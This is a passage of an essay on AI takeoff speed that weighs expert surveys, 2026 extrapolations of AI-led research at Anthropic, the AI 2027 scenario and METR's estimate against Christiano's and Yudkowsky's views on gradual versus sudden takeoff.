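Researchers used to think a fast takeoff was possible but unlikely. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled several groups of AI experts in 2012 and 2013. The median estimates were a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance that it would arrive within 30 years.

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback would make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Of those who answered, 12% thought the argument quite likely to be right, 17% likely, 21% about as likely as not, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. When Grace's team asked again in 2022, the median researcher gave it about an even chance.

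People answered both surveys before AI was doing much AI research, so they had almost no data to go on. They were also experts in building AI, not in predicting how a whole research process will behave when some of its workers are machines. Their answers are most useful for showing how much they disagreed. Half of the researchers leaned clearly against the argument and more than a quarter leaned clearly towards it, so the split doesn't mean that each of them was uncertain.

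Forecasts made in 2026 use the companies' own data. Todd, quoted by TheZvi, extrapolated Anthropic's data on the share of its research that AI leads. If that trend continued, Claude would lead the company's internal research by the middle of 2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. TheZvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

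Extrapolating the trend is rightly called naive, because AI may take over the easy parts of research quickly and the remaining parts much more slowly, and leading a project isn't the same as doing it without help. But forecasters who ignored the trend would have done badly too. Greenblatt's prediction for 2026 was well below METR's central estimate, and TheZvi complains that people who changed their views substantially after the report should have done so earlier.

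*AI 2027*, a scenario written in the spring of 2025, is easier to check because it gives dates. Its fictional company uses AI to double the pace of its algorithmic progress in late 2026 and to triple it in January 2027. TheZvi judges that the real world is several months ahead of this. The comparison is rough, since the scenario's figures exclude progress from larger training runs and METR's include it. If those runs supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and didn't speed up, algorithmic progress must have tripled for the total to double, which would put Anthropic about three months ahead of the scenario. With METR's lower figure of 1.3 for the total, algorithmic progress would be only 1.6 times as fast as before, and Anthropic would be behind the fictional company.

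### Has Christiano changed sides?

Christiano, the best-known advocate of gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress. It would be easy to take this as a victory for Yudkowsky.

The change is smaller than it looks. Christiano already called an intelligence explosion very likely in his 2018 essay, but he disputed that the world would look ordinary until shortly before it. He expected AI to speed up research a little, then more, then enormously, with each stage visible to anyone measuring. METR's doubling looks like one of the early stages. In the last row of the table, the pace never jumps, yet the company makes 16 years of progress in the third year. Anyone who believes in that kind of curve should expect very rapid progress after its early part.

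Yudkowsky could correctly reply that a modest speed-up from AI assistants doesn't rule out a sudden jump later, when AI can do the research alone. METR's evidence doesn't rule one out either. But the strong version of his view, that there would be few signs before the jump, fits the evidence less well than it did.

Christiano's other prediction looks less likely to hold. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Suppose that one-year doubling began in the autumn of 2030. Output would have to double between the autumn of 2026 and then, and if it grew by 3% in the first year, it would need to grow by about 25% in each of the other three. The world economy has never grown anywhere near that fast. AI could therefore improve smoothly inside the companies, as Christiano expected, and the takeoff could still count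 as fast by his test because the rest of the economy hadn't had time to adjust.
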